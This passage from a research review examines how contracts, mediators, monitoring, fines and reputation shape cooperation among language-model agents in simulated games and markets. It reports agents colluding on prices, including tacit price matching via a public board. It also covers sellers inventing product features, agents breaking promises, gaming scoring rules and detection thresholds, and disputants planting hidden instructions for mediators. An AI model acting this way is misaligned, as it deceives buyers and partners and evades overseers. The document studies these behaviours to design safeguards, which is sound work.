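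In the stag hunt, contracts raised GPT-4o's average only from 3.25 to 3.53 points and did not raise Qwen3-30B's at all, while the other models earned between 4.5 and 4.9. Under the reputation mechanism, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged at least 4.8 of the possible 5 points. They could evidently play the stag hunt well, so the contract stage seems to have caused their low scores. A later model may handle that stage better.

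### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let two copies of a model negotiate terms in conversation. The agents then cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's color, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

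Agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but an agent that no longer needs its partner can save a chip by breaking its promise. Economists call this the hold-up problem, where whoever pays first depends on the other's goodwill.

A contract negotiated before the first move can solve this by listing the squares each agent will pay for. In the code version, a judge model turns the negotiation into a structured list, both agents confirm it, and software makes the transfers. In the plain-language version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move. The table shows how often both agents reached the goal.

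| Model | No contract | Code | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26% | 68% | 29% |
| Mean | 60% | 79% | 57% |

Code contracts greatly helped the three models that did worst without them and made little difference to the rest. The two small declines are well within the margin of error. Plain-language contracts helped some models but hurt others, and Llama 4 Maverick lost 33 points. A designer who tested only GPT-4.1 would have concluded that both kinds help.

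Enforcement probably explains much of the gain from code. In another version of the game, agents swapped chips immediately, so neither had to rely on a later promise. There, code contracts raised the mean only from 65% to 71%. They had a large effect when GPT-4.1 played Qwen3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points and Qwen 51.5. A code contract raised GPT-4.1's average to 48.5 and Qwen's to 65.2.

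The plain-language contracts failed even though they covered about as much as the code contracts. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, so agents usually had to arrange further help. Agents with plain-language contracts proposed less than half as many extra deals as those with code contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an insufficient contract.

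Misreadings by the judge may also have contributed. The researchers found only three errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, but that count excludes moves it wrongly refused. In the code version, the agents also saw a short list of the terms and had to confirm it, which may have shown them what was missing. Giving both agents a plain-language summary to sign would separate the effect of confirming the terms from the effect of code. If the summary closed the gap, designers could keep plain language and add a confirmation step.

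### Programs that read each other

Players can also commit by publishing the procedure that will decide for them. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the source code of the other player's program before choosing an action. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and earn 2 points each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Nobody has to collect a payment, but both players need assurance that the published program is the one that runs. The test for an exact copy is also brittle, because an extra space in one program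 would make both defect.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models can understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. The model therefore relied mainly on the logic of the code. Its error rate, about one program in every six to eight, is still high for an agent deciding whether to trust a stranger.

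In the main experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs for ten successive games of ten rounds each. Between games, they read the opponent's previous program and could revise their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not earn substantially more than them.

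Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which higher-scoring types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

This is weak evidence that readable code caused the cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when agents adapted to the history of play. Simple reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat, which do not need to read code, did well in the prisoner's dilemma. The study also had no comparison group whose code stayed hidden. A one-round game, played with and without access to the opponent's code, would measure the effect of readable code more directly.

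### Enforcers and unforeseen cases

In the contract experiments, software recorded every relevant action and made every transfer the contract required. A real enforcer misses some violations. If it detects a lone defection with probability p, the expected value of a payment of t points is p × t, so t has to exceed 1/p. A payment of 2 points therefore works only if the enforcer catches more than half of lone defections.

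A larger payment can make up for poor detection, but only if the defector can pay it. In the board game, an agent that cannot deliver a chip it owes under a code contract scores zero, but there is no equivalent penalty for an agent whose account is already empty. The payoffs must also be transferable, so that what one player gives up is worth as much to the other. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an item to which its owner is emotionally attached.

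Raising the payment t does not prevent bribery. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point if nobody collects the payment, so it can offer the enforcer anything less than 1 point not to collect it and still gain.

Even an honest enforcer can enforce only what the contract covers. Economists argue that contracts are always incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing them all down would cost too much, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this argument to AI alignment in 2019, and it holds equally for a marketplace's rules. A contract that pays for each item delivered by Friday may not cover items that break on Saturday, and a capable agent may look for such gaps.

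A contract can be useful without being complete. The contracts in Wyse and colleagues' game were incomplete even though the agents could see every square. On the boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, code contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per agent, yet they raised the share of games in which both finished from 61% to 79%. The agents filled some of the remaining gaps with voluntary deals. Filling gaps this way works when both agents still want the deal to succeed, but not when one of them profits from the gap.

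Another option is to pay for outcomes, so that the parties don't have to list every action. Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in which an agent that reached its goal gave its partner an agreed number of points. The contracts covered any route to the goal, even an unplanned one, but both agents finished in only 62% of games, compared with 60% without a contract. One reason may be that the payments were too small. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed 10 points each way as a fair contract, but each chip is worth 5 points to the agent that gives it up, so 10 points only makes up for two chips.

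A third answer is to write contracts in plain language, since a judge could then apply an agreement's purpose to cases that its text does not mention. The experiment did not test this, because the judge could only decide whether the agreement covered a move, not supply missing terms. Wyse and colleagues caution that code contracts may do less well in volatile environments. More capable agents will probably write better contracts and also find more of the gaps in them, and these experiments cannot show which effect will be larger.

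### Commitment to a threat

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose one player publishes a program it can't change before the other chooses. The program cooperates 60% of the time if the other player commits to cooperating, and otherwise always defects. The other player earns 1.2 points on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The player with the program earns 2.4 points on average, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. If both players publish such programs, neither meets the other's condition and both defect.

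Requiring every player's signature gives some protection, because a player can refuse a contract that would leave it worse off than no contract. It gives less protection against an agent that can punish refusal, for instance by binding itself to harm anyone who does not sign.

The nearest evidence comes from the outcome-based contracts on boards where only one agent needed help. When the stronger agent made take-it-or-leave-it offers, the weaker agent promised it an average of 7.4 points more than it promised in return. GPT-4.1 in the stronger position secured a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's situation and 5.1 when they could not. In one negotiation it demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, giving no points in return.

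These agents threatened only to walk away, and nothing bound them to carry out the threat. An experiment could let one player commit to a program first, then record whether that player demands an unequal share and whether the other accepts. Without such evidence, a marketplace has good reason to enforce only the commitments that every affected party has signed.

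## Mediators between AI agents

A contract makes some players pay after each has chosen an action, but players can also bring in a mediator before anyone acts. In game theory, a mediator is often a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. In everyday language, a mediator talks to the parties in a dispute, finds out what each wants and proposes terms. A delegation mediator changes what players can gain, while a conversational mediator changes what they know or how they see the dispute, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does.

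### Handing over the decision

Suppose a mediator publishes a plan for the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Players may also act for themselves. The table shows the row player's points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
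| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating always earns more than cooperating. It earns as much as defecting when the other player acts alone, and one point more when the other player delegates. Delegating therefore never earns less than either alternative, which makes it weakly dominant. If both players delegate, each gets 2 points. Tewolde and colleagues took this kind of mediator from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009).

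The mediator does not transfer points between players, so it works even where they cannot pay each other. But it must control the actions of those who delegate. A player who could secretly take back its decision would defect while the mediator cooperated, and earn 3 points.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium, as it does under the other mechanisms. A player who expects the other to defect gets 1 point whether it delegates or not, so a fee on every delegation would make defecting the better choice. An operator can avoid this by charging only when both players delegate, and delegating stays weakly dominant as long as the fee is less than 1 point.

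Under this plan, a player who cooperates without delegating does badly, because the mediator defects against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08 points in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator. That is more than mutual cooperation gives, so some partners must have cooperated while Claude or its mediator defected. A plan that cooperated even for a lone delegator would protect such players, but it would fail because anyone facing a delegator could get 3 points by defecting.

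### Drafting a plan and using it

Tewolde and colleagues believe they were the first to test delegation mediators with language models. The models drafted plans and voted on them, as they did with contracts. Each plan had to assign the same action to every model that delegated.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rates were about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of these games, as were Qwen3-30B's in the traveler's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

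A drafter can easily go wrong in the public goods game. If all three players delegate and the mediator contributes for them, each gets 1.5 points. A player who withdraws and keeps its point gets 2 if the mediator still contributes for the other two, but only 1 if it doesn't. To keep all three delegating, the plan must therefore stop contributing for the other two if one stays out. A drafter who reasons that two contributions are better than none will write a plan that every player wants to leave.

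More plans work in the traveler's dilemma. A plan that charges 5 when both sellers delegate gives an equilibrium as long as it charges a lone delegator's customers less than 5. However, no plan can make delegating weakly dominant in this game or in the trust game, because the mediator has to choose one action for a lone delegator without knowing what the other player is doing. In the trust game, for example, an investor should hand over the money only if the partner will share. Delegating is therefore the best choice only for players who expect the others to delegate too.

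GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when its plan was sound. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this is why contracts did better than mediation in the mixed population. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with a mediator and Qwen3-30B averaged 0.58, while the other four configurations averaged between 0.76 and 0.87.

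These failures are unlikely to persist in models that reliably choose the action with the higher payoff. An operator can also prevent drafting errors by writing the plan instead of leaving it to the models. The case for delegation mediators therefore depends mainly on the payoffs, and it should hold for later models that understand the plan and cannot get around it.

### Disputes in which every party is a model

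There is little evidence on conversational mediators between AI agents. Two simulations from 2025 use language models for every party, but both were built to imitate disputes between people. Neither gives the parties points to earn, so they can't show how agents that maximize a payoff respond to a mediator.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) based their simulations on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played the disputants and the mediator. The mediator received the facts of the case and proposed a solution, and the disputants then bargained for up to five rounds. The researchers counted mediation as a success if every disputant accepted the final solution.

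Mediation succeeded in 82% of cases when the disputants had no particular instructions. The rate fell to 29% when one disputant was told to compete, putting its own interests first, and to 11% when all were. When all were told to compromise, it rose to 99%.

These figures describe how disputants with different dispositions behaved under a single institution. The main experiments had no group without a mediator, so they do not show how many disputes would have ended in agreement without one. The competing disputants may also be more stubborn than self-interested agents, because a model playing an aggressive character may refuse a final offer that beats going to court. An agent that maximizes its owner's gain should accept any such offer.

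*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiations with and without a mediator. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the negotiators in six scenarios from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, such as a contract negotiation between a drug company and a health insurer. Each negotiator had a ranking of the options on every topic. GPT-4.1 was the mediator, in two versions. The generic one used simple prompts, while the "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication before deciding whether to speak.

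The table shows how much agreement rose between the first and last ten turns, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

| Negotiators' instructions | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate others | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
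| Compete | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator added about 4 points among competing and accommodating negotiators, subtracted about 4 among those who avoided conflict, and made no difference among those without an assigned style. The sign of D(a), as defined in the second section, therefore depends on the agents, and a designer cannot assume that adding a mediator will help or even do no harm. The averages come without error margins, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

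The outcome measure is also a weak guide to whether the parties got a good deal. GPT-4.1 scored agreement from the transcripts, counting a cooperative tone and shared goals as well as acceptance of terms, so two agents could score well by sounding agreeable while missing a deal that would make both better off.

### What experiments with people can add

Experiments with human disputants can show whether a model has the skills of a mediator. But those skills may not have the same effect on the outcome when the parties are AI agents, which may not get angry or calm down as people do.

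In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played sellers in an argument with a GPT-4o buyer over a basketball jersey. Some had a GPT-5 mediator, some had a human mediator without professional training, and some had no mediator. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages than before them, while human mediators had no significant effect on negative emotion. Yet someone still walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences were not statistically significant.

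Finding trades is the more relevant skill for AI parties, because the gain from a trade does not depend on anybody's mood. The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The buyer assigned 57 of its 100 points to a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. The average seller assigned 39 points to refusing the refund and 30 to getting the review removed. If the seller gives a refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 30, for a total of 87. If neither concedes, the buyer gets 14 and the seller 39, for a total of 53. However, the evidence that the AI mediator helped the parties realize such gains was only marginally significant.

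Hale and Gratch also gave the mediators both sides' preferences, so the experiment did not test whether the mediators could discover these themselves. Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested this in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* with 38 students preparing for a dispute between roommates. Their GPT-4o system talked privately with 20 of the students and estimated each one's priorities and attitudes. Its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professional mediators who talked to the other 18. But the students had little reason to mislead the system, while an agent negotiating for its owner may have a strong reason to do so.

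### Neutral, discreet and hard to sway

A delegation mediator's plan is public, so players can check that it treats them alike. A conversational mediator's neutrality is harder to check. One test is to present the same dispute twice, swapping the parties' names and speaking order the second time. If the proposed terms change, the mediator is responding to something other than the merits.

Flattery can undermine neutrality even when both sides receive it. In Bergen and Kraus's first study, 36.6% of the AI mediator's messages contained affirmation, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. On average, students who talked to the AI came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to rate them as less important. Revised prompts lowered the AI's rate to 16.8%. Developers can correct excess affirmation this way, but it may return with a new model.

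A mediator that pursues agreement for its own sake can also favor the stronger party, since the easiest way to get agreement is to press whichever side gives in more readily. When all the disputants in Chen, Li and colleagues' simulation put the others' interests first, acceptance rose from 82% to 97%, but the disputants' satisfaction fell slightly. An operator that rewards a mediator only for closing deals would encourage this. It would be better to judge the mediator by comparing each party's result with what that party could get without a deal.

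A more capable disputant may also persuade the mediator with misleading arguments, or hide instructions to it in a document. A delegation mediator that follows a fixed plan is immune because it does not consider arguments. Conversational mediators have to respond to what disputants tell them, so they may become easier to manipulate as disputants become more persuasive, unless mediators improve as fast.

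Confidentiality matters because parties reveal useful information only if it will not be used against them. If a seller would accept 40 points and a buyer would pay 60, a mediator that has both figures can tell that a deal is possible. But if it reveals the buyer's limit, the seller can hold out for 59. Telling a model to keep secrets is a weak safeguard because a clever question may get around the instruction. A stronger safeguard is to run a separate copy of the model for each party, as Bergen and Kraus's design allows, and let the copies exchange only a fixed type of message, such as whether the two limits overlap. Neither copy then receives the other party's limit, so neither can leak it.

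Such copies may still not be independent of the parties. A disputant running on the same model as the mediator could rehearse its arguments on its own copy and use the ones that work. Results from Liu and colleagues hint that sharing a model matters. In one scenario where the negotiators ran on Claude Sonnet 4, agreement rose by 4.7 points with a mediator on the same model, compared with 9.0 with GPT-4.1 and 9.3 with o4-mini. But Claude may have been the worst mediator of the three. To find out, researchers would have to test every mediator with negotiators based on each of the models. They would also need disputes in which only one side shares the mediator's model, because sharing a model can't lead to favoritism when all sides do.

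The same concern applies to the mediator's evaluator. As the judge, GPT-4.1 rated its own interventions 4.8 out of 5 for social intelligence and those of the other two models about 3.8, although o4-mini achieved slightly more agreement.

### A limit that better mediators cannot remove

Even a neutral, discreet and independent mediator would depend on what the parties tell it. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this limits every possible mediator.

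Their theorem concerns a seller with a single item and one buyer. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and either might value it more. The theorem shows that if both report whatever serves them best, no procedure can meet three conditions at once: a trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, no outside money is needed, and neither party expects to lose by taking part.

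A mediator could ask both sides for their values and, if the buyer's report is higher, set the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer honestly reports 60 and the seller honestly reports 40, they trade at 50 and each gains 10 points. But the buyer can lower the price by reporting less, and the seller can raise it by reporting more.

If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely for each side, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer who values the item at 60 reports about 48 and a seller who values it at 40 reports about 52. The mediator sees no room for a deal, and each side misses a possible gain of 10 points. In this equilibrium, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 points. The parties obtain about 84% of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better under these conditions.

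The mediator could encourage honesty by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 60, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 20 points. The theorem implies that no other scheme can entirely remove the need for a subsidy while the parties remain free to walk away.

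A more capable mediator does not change this, because the obstacle is the parties' incentive to misreport. The limit disappears only when one of the assumptions fails. If everyone knows that the buyer values the item at more than 60 and the seller at less than 40, a fixed price of 50 is enough. A mediator that could inspect the agents' instructions might learn the owners' true price limits, though owners would then have a reason to leave them out. The theorem also does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma with a delegation mediator, where all payoffs are public.

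The 84% figure would be a useful benchmark for experiments with AI agents. Researchers could give two agents private values drawn from 0 to 100 and record what share of the possible gains they obtain with and without a mediator. If the share stayed well above 84% over many trials, at least one side would probably be reporting more honestly than its self-interest requires. The high share would then depend on the models' disposition, and a later model that shaded its reports in its own favor would bring it back down.

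## Monitoring, reputation and sanctions

A mediator depends on what the parties choose to tell it, but a marketplace can also watch what agents do and penalize those who break its rules. The penalty may be a fine, a suspension or a bad record that reduces the agent's future business. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the offense.

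### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an agent can gain 10 points by cheating a customer, and the marketplace detects 25% of such cases. With a fine of 30 points, a cheating agent would lose 7.5 points to fines on average and still come out 2.5 points ahead. The fine must exceed 40 points for cheating to result in an average loss. As with the contract payments discussed earlier, the detection probability times the fine must exceed the gain from the offense.

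This deterrence condition assumes that the agent weighs average gains against average losses, knows the detection rate and believes that the marketplace will collect the fine. The agent must also be able to pay. An agent with only 30 points to lose will cheat even if the fine is 1,000, because its average loss is at most 7.5 points.

The detection rate may also depend on the agent. If a more capable agent hides its offenses well enough to be caught only 10% of the time, the fine must exceed 100. False accusations raise the required fine too. If the marketplace wrongly fines 5% of honest agents, honesty lowers the risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 50 instead of 40. At a fine of 50, an honest agent loses 2.5 points on average.

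### A regulator in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* reports an experiment with fines in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sell two products, and each firm makes one of them more cheaply than its rival. They can collude by dividing the market, with each firm selling only the one it makes more cheaply. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 settled into this arrangement without communicating or being told to collude.

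In that earlier study, a firm pays $40 a unit for one product and $50 for the other, and each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold. Each firm earns about $1,444 a round in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms divide the market, each sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800, so collusion gains each firm about $356 a round.

The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The researchers prompted the firms to maximize their long-run profit. They ran 90 markets with no further rules, 90 with a written notice that prohibited collusion and specialization, and 90 with monitoring and penalties.

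In the monitored markets, software checked the firms' public quantities for four signs of collusion: both firms changing output in the same direction at once, their quantities staying unusually alike, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specializing in one product. When a sign crossed its threshold, the software opened a case. A published rule graph listed the statuses a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them. A warning cost nothing. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. A firm could return to good standing when its warning expired, or earn credits toward a lower fine by avoiding violations for two rounds.

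These fines are large enough to deter collusion if detection works reasonably well. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which outweighs the $356 gain if the regulator catches more than 56% of collusive rounds. At the top rate, catching 20% is enough. The quantities are public, so software should easily detect firms that keep dividing the market.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialization and market dominance exceeded their competitive equilibrium levels. The mean score was 3.100 without rules, 3.022 with the written prohibition and 1.822 with enforcement. The share of markets with severe collusion was 50.0%, 44.4% and 5.6%, respectively.

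The table gives each pairing's mean score without rules and how much the prohibition and enforcement changed it.

| Firms | No rules | Change with written prohibition | Change with enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
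| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

Enforcement lowered collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition lowered it for Grok, raised it for GPT-5 Mini, and had little effect in the other pairings. A designer who had tested the prohibition only on Grok would have thought it worked.

The threat of a fine rarely prevented violations from the start. The regulator acted in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Firms seem to have changed their behavior mostly after the regulator acted against them.

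### What the fines contributed

The contrast between the last two conditions is good evidence that a written prohibition alone is a weak institution for agents with a profit goal. It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement, because firms in the monitored markets also received a notice every round with their own status, their rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition also banned specialization, but its text never changed and gave no feedback.

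Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish sanctions from the features that make them understandable, proportionate and reversible. The rule graph supplied the sanctions and these features together. To measure the effect of the fines alone, researchers would need a condition with the same notices but no deductions from profit. If collusion fell just as much, the advice in the notices would probably be responsible, and another model might ignore it.

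The collusion score can also miss firms that keep prices high, so a lower score does not guarantee that customers pay less. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 25 of the other. Both prices stay at $70, as in a divided market, whereas competition would lower them to about $63. Each firm earns $1,550, more than under competition. Yet both specialization and dominance are below their competitive levels, so the experiment would give this market a collusion score of 0. The regulator's check for unusually similar quantities might catch these firms, depending on its threshold, but *Institutional AI* warns that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

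### Public prices can help sellers collude

Being able to see what firms do can help the firms coordinate prices, as well as help regulators monitor them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices instead of quantities. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

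This is plausible because a seller who undercuts a cartel gains customers only until the others respond, and a public board lets them respond immediately. The board also helps buyers compare prices, so hiding it could do harm too. However, matching prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. A shared price that stayed well above the wholesale price would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic gives no price levels for this condition. A designer can still conclude that closing a private channel may not stop price coordination.

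### What a good record is worth

Anthropic writes that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". A marketplace can give them one by showing each agent's past conduct to its future partners. Those partners can then punish cheating by refusing to cooperate, without anyone having to collect a fine.

The prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues shows how strongly partners must react to a player's record for the player to gain from cooperating. Cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 point now, while a partner's cooperation raises it by 2 points whatever the player does. Suppose future partners look only at the last round, and cooperate with probability G if the player cooperated and B if it defected. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating now raises the player's expected future score by 0.8 × 2 × (G − B) points. This is more than the 1 point lost only if G is more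 than 62.5 percentage points above B.

The models punished bad records: they defected between 80% and 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so B was at most 20%. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Taken at face value, this means an agent with a good record would gain by discarding its identity and returning as a newcomer.

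A less troubling explanation is timing. The players all started together, so partners lacked a history only in the first round. The models may have been more generous at first and become warier later, whatever their partners had done. Adding a new player in a later round would distinguish the two explanations.

The models' reasoning sometimes included arguments about reciprocity when the same players met again, but not under reputation, where partners keep changing. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions in that setting.

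Players in the experiment did worse with an extended record of past play, although in theory the extra detail should help. If an agent defects to punish a cheat, its own record shows a defection. A stranger who sees only that record cannot tell the punishment from exploitation and may punish the agent in turn. The extended record lets the stranger tell them apart because it also shows whom the agent defected against and what that partner had done before. Tewolde and colleagues note that people also often prefer the simpler way of judging each other.

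Later models may read records better. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options using reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Nobody had told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. In a route-choice task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Being able to detect false reports would help agents interpret a history but would not by itself make them reward a good one.

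### Reviews, payments and scores

Public reviews had a large effect in *House Rules*, which studies agents that trade code, play in a poker tournament and talk in a public chat. Across 39 runs and some additional matched comparisons, the researchers varied the rules but kept the task the same. When they removed public reviews, purchases over three hours fell from 12.2 to 2.5, although the prompt still encouraged cooperation.

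Buyers have a good reason to react this way. Suppose half the programs on sale work, a working program is worth 10 points to the buyer, and each program costs 6. Without reviews, a program is worth 5 points on average, so a careful buyer buys nothing. If reviews reveal which programs work, the buyer can buy only those and gain 4 points on each. But reviews also add text that may encourage agents to buy regardless of its content. A version with reviews assigned to programs at random would test this. If purchases stayed high, the agents would not be using the reviews' content.

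Purchases rose instead, from 12.2 to 32.0, when buyers paid nothing but sellers still received points. Buyers who pay nothing should take any program that might be useful, and two agents could even raise each other's scores by exchanging worthless code. The number of purchases is therefore a poor measure of how well a market works, and many of the 32.0 may have been wasteful.

The scoring rule also changed behavior. When agents' scores depended on their placement, 19 of 291 agent-runs showed what the paper calls extreme laddering. Shuffling the outcomes within each game would produce an expected 0.76 such runs. Another rule equalized ratings, but its effect depended on which agents took part, so a designer could not assume that it would work the same way in a different population.

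An institution that removes low-scoring agents can punish the wrong ones. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labor market, the agent that posts a task evaluates the finished work and sets the payment. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. An agent that underpays for good work keeps more of its money and is less likely to be removed, unless others learn to avoid it.

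Reputation also requires agents to be identifiable, but an identity label can help agents find partners for collusion as well as for honest trade. When *House Rules* made model families visible, one agent invited others of the same model to coordinate with it. None answered, so this is weak evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

### Penalties when complaints are unreliable

A marketplace often cannot tell whether a complaint is true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Language models wrote product listings in a simulated market, where the platform saw only complaints. Some buyers complained because a false claim had misled them, while others were satisfied but complained by mistake.

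Telling the sellers to be honest did not work well. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features they added to their listings were false. Other language models, acting as buyers, chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

The platform gives each seller a rating r between 0 and 1, which recovers gradually. If D is the share of sales that draw complaints, the penalty subtracted from the rating is

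c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

where c sets the overall strength. There is no penalty if D is below 7.5%. Honest sellers drew complaints on about 5% of sales, so this margin protected them and they kept all of their sales. A flat penalty on every complaint cost them 9%, and three established methods for rating sellers or detecting changes each cost them 4%.

The factor 1 + 3.6r makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with the highest rating as for one with the lowest. Buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. To satisfy the deterrence condition, the penalty must rise to make up for the lower detection rate. But the platform cannot measure how far detection falls, since it never learns which buyers a seller has misled, so the figure of 3.6 depends on an assumption about buyers.

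The penalty protected buyers even from sellers who kept lying, because the simulation sent fewer buyers to sellers with low ratings. In a real marketplace, the operator would have to do this through its search rankings or rely on buyers to consider ratings.

Making the sellers honest was harder. The penalty alone hardly changed how often they lied, even though lying now reduced their sales. Perhaps they did not connect the lost sales with their false claims. Yang and colleagues therefore sent each seller a note whenever its rating fell, telling it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider behavior that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. The rate of false claims fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 62 for Llama 3.3, the two open-weight models, and by 17 for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note sent at the same moments had almost no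 effect, with or without the penalty.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. Their main comparison does not establish this, because no group received the real note at the same moments without also facing the penalty. They also report that a version of the note shown every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. The wording alone may therefore make sellers cautious, and a later model could react to it differently.

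The note is also hard to use in practice, because it goes in the seller's prompt, which the operator of an open marketplace does not control. The operator could include similar advice when it announces a lower rating, as the Cournot regulator did in its notices. A more capable seller might connect its lies with its lost sales without a note, but it might also learn to keep complaints just below the threshold.

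Without a persistent memory, sellers began lying again once their ratings recovered and the notes stopped. When the software instead kept the note in the prompt for the rest of the run, false claims stayed at about 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama.

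## Memory, reasoning and other scaffolding choices

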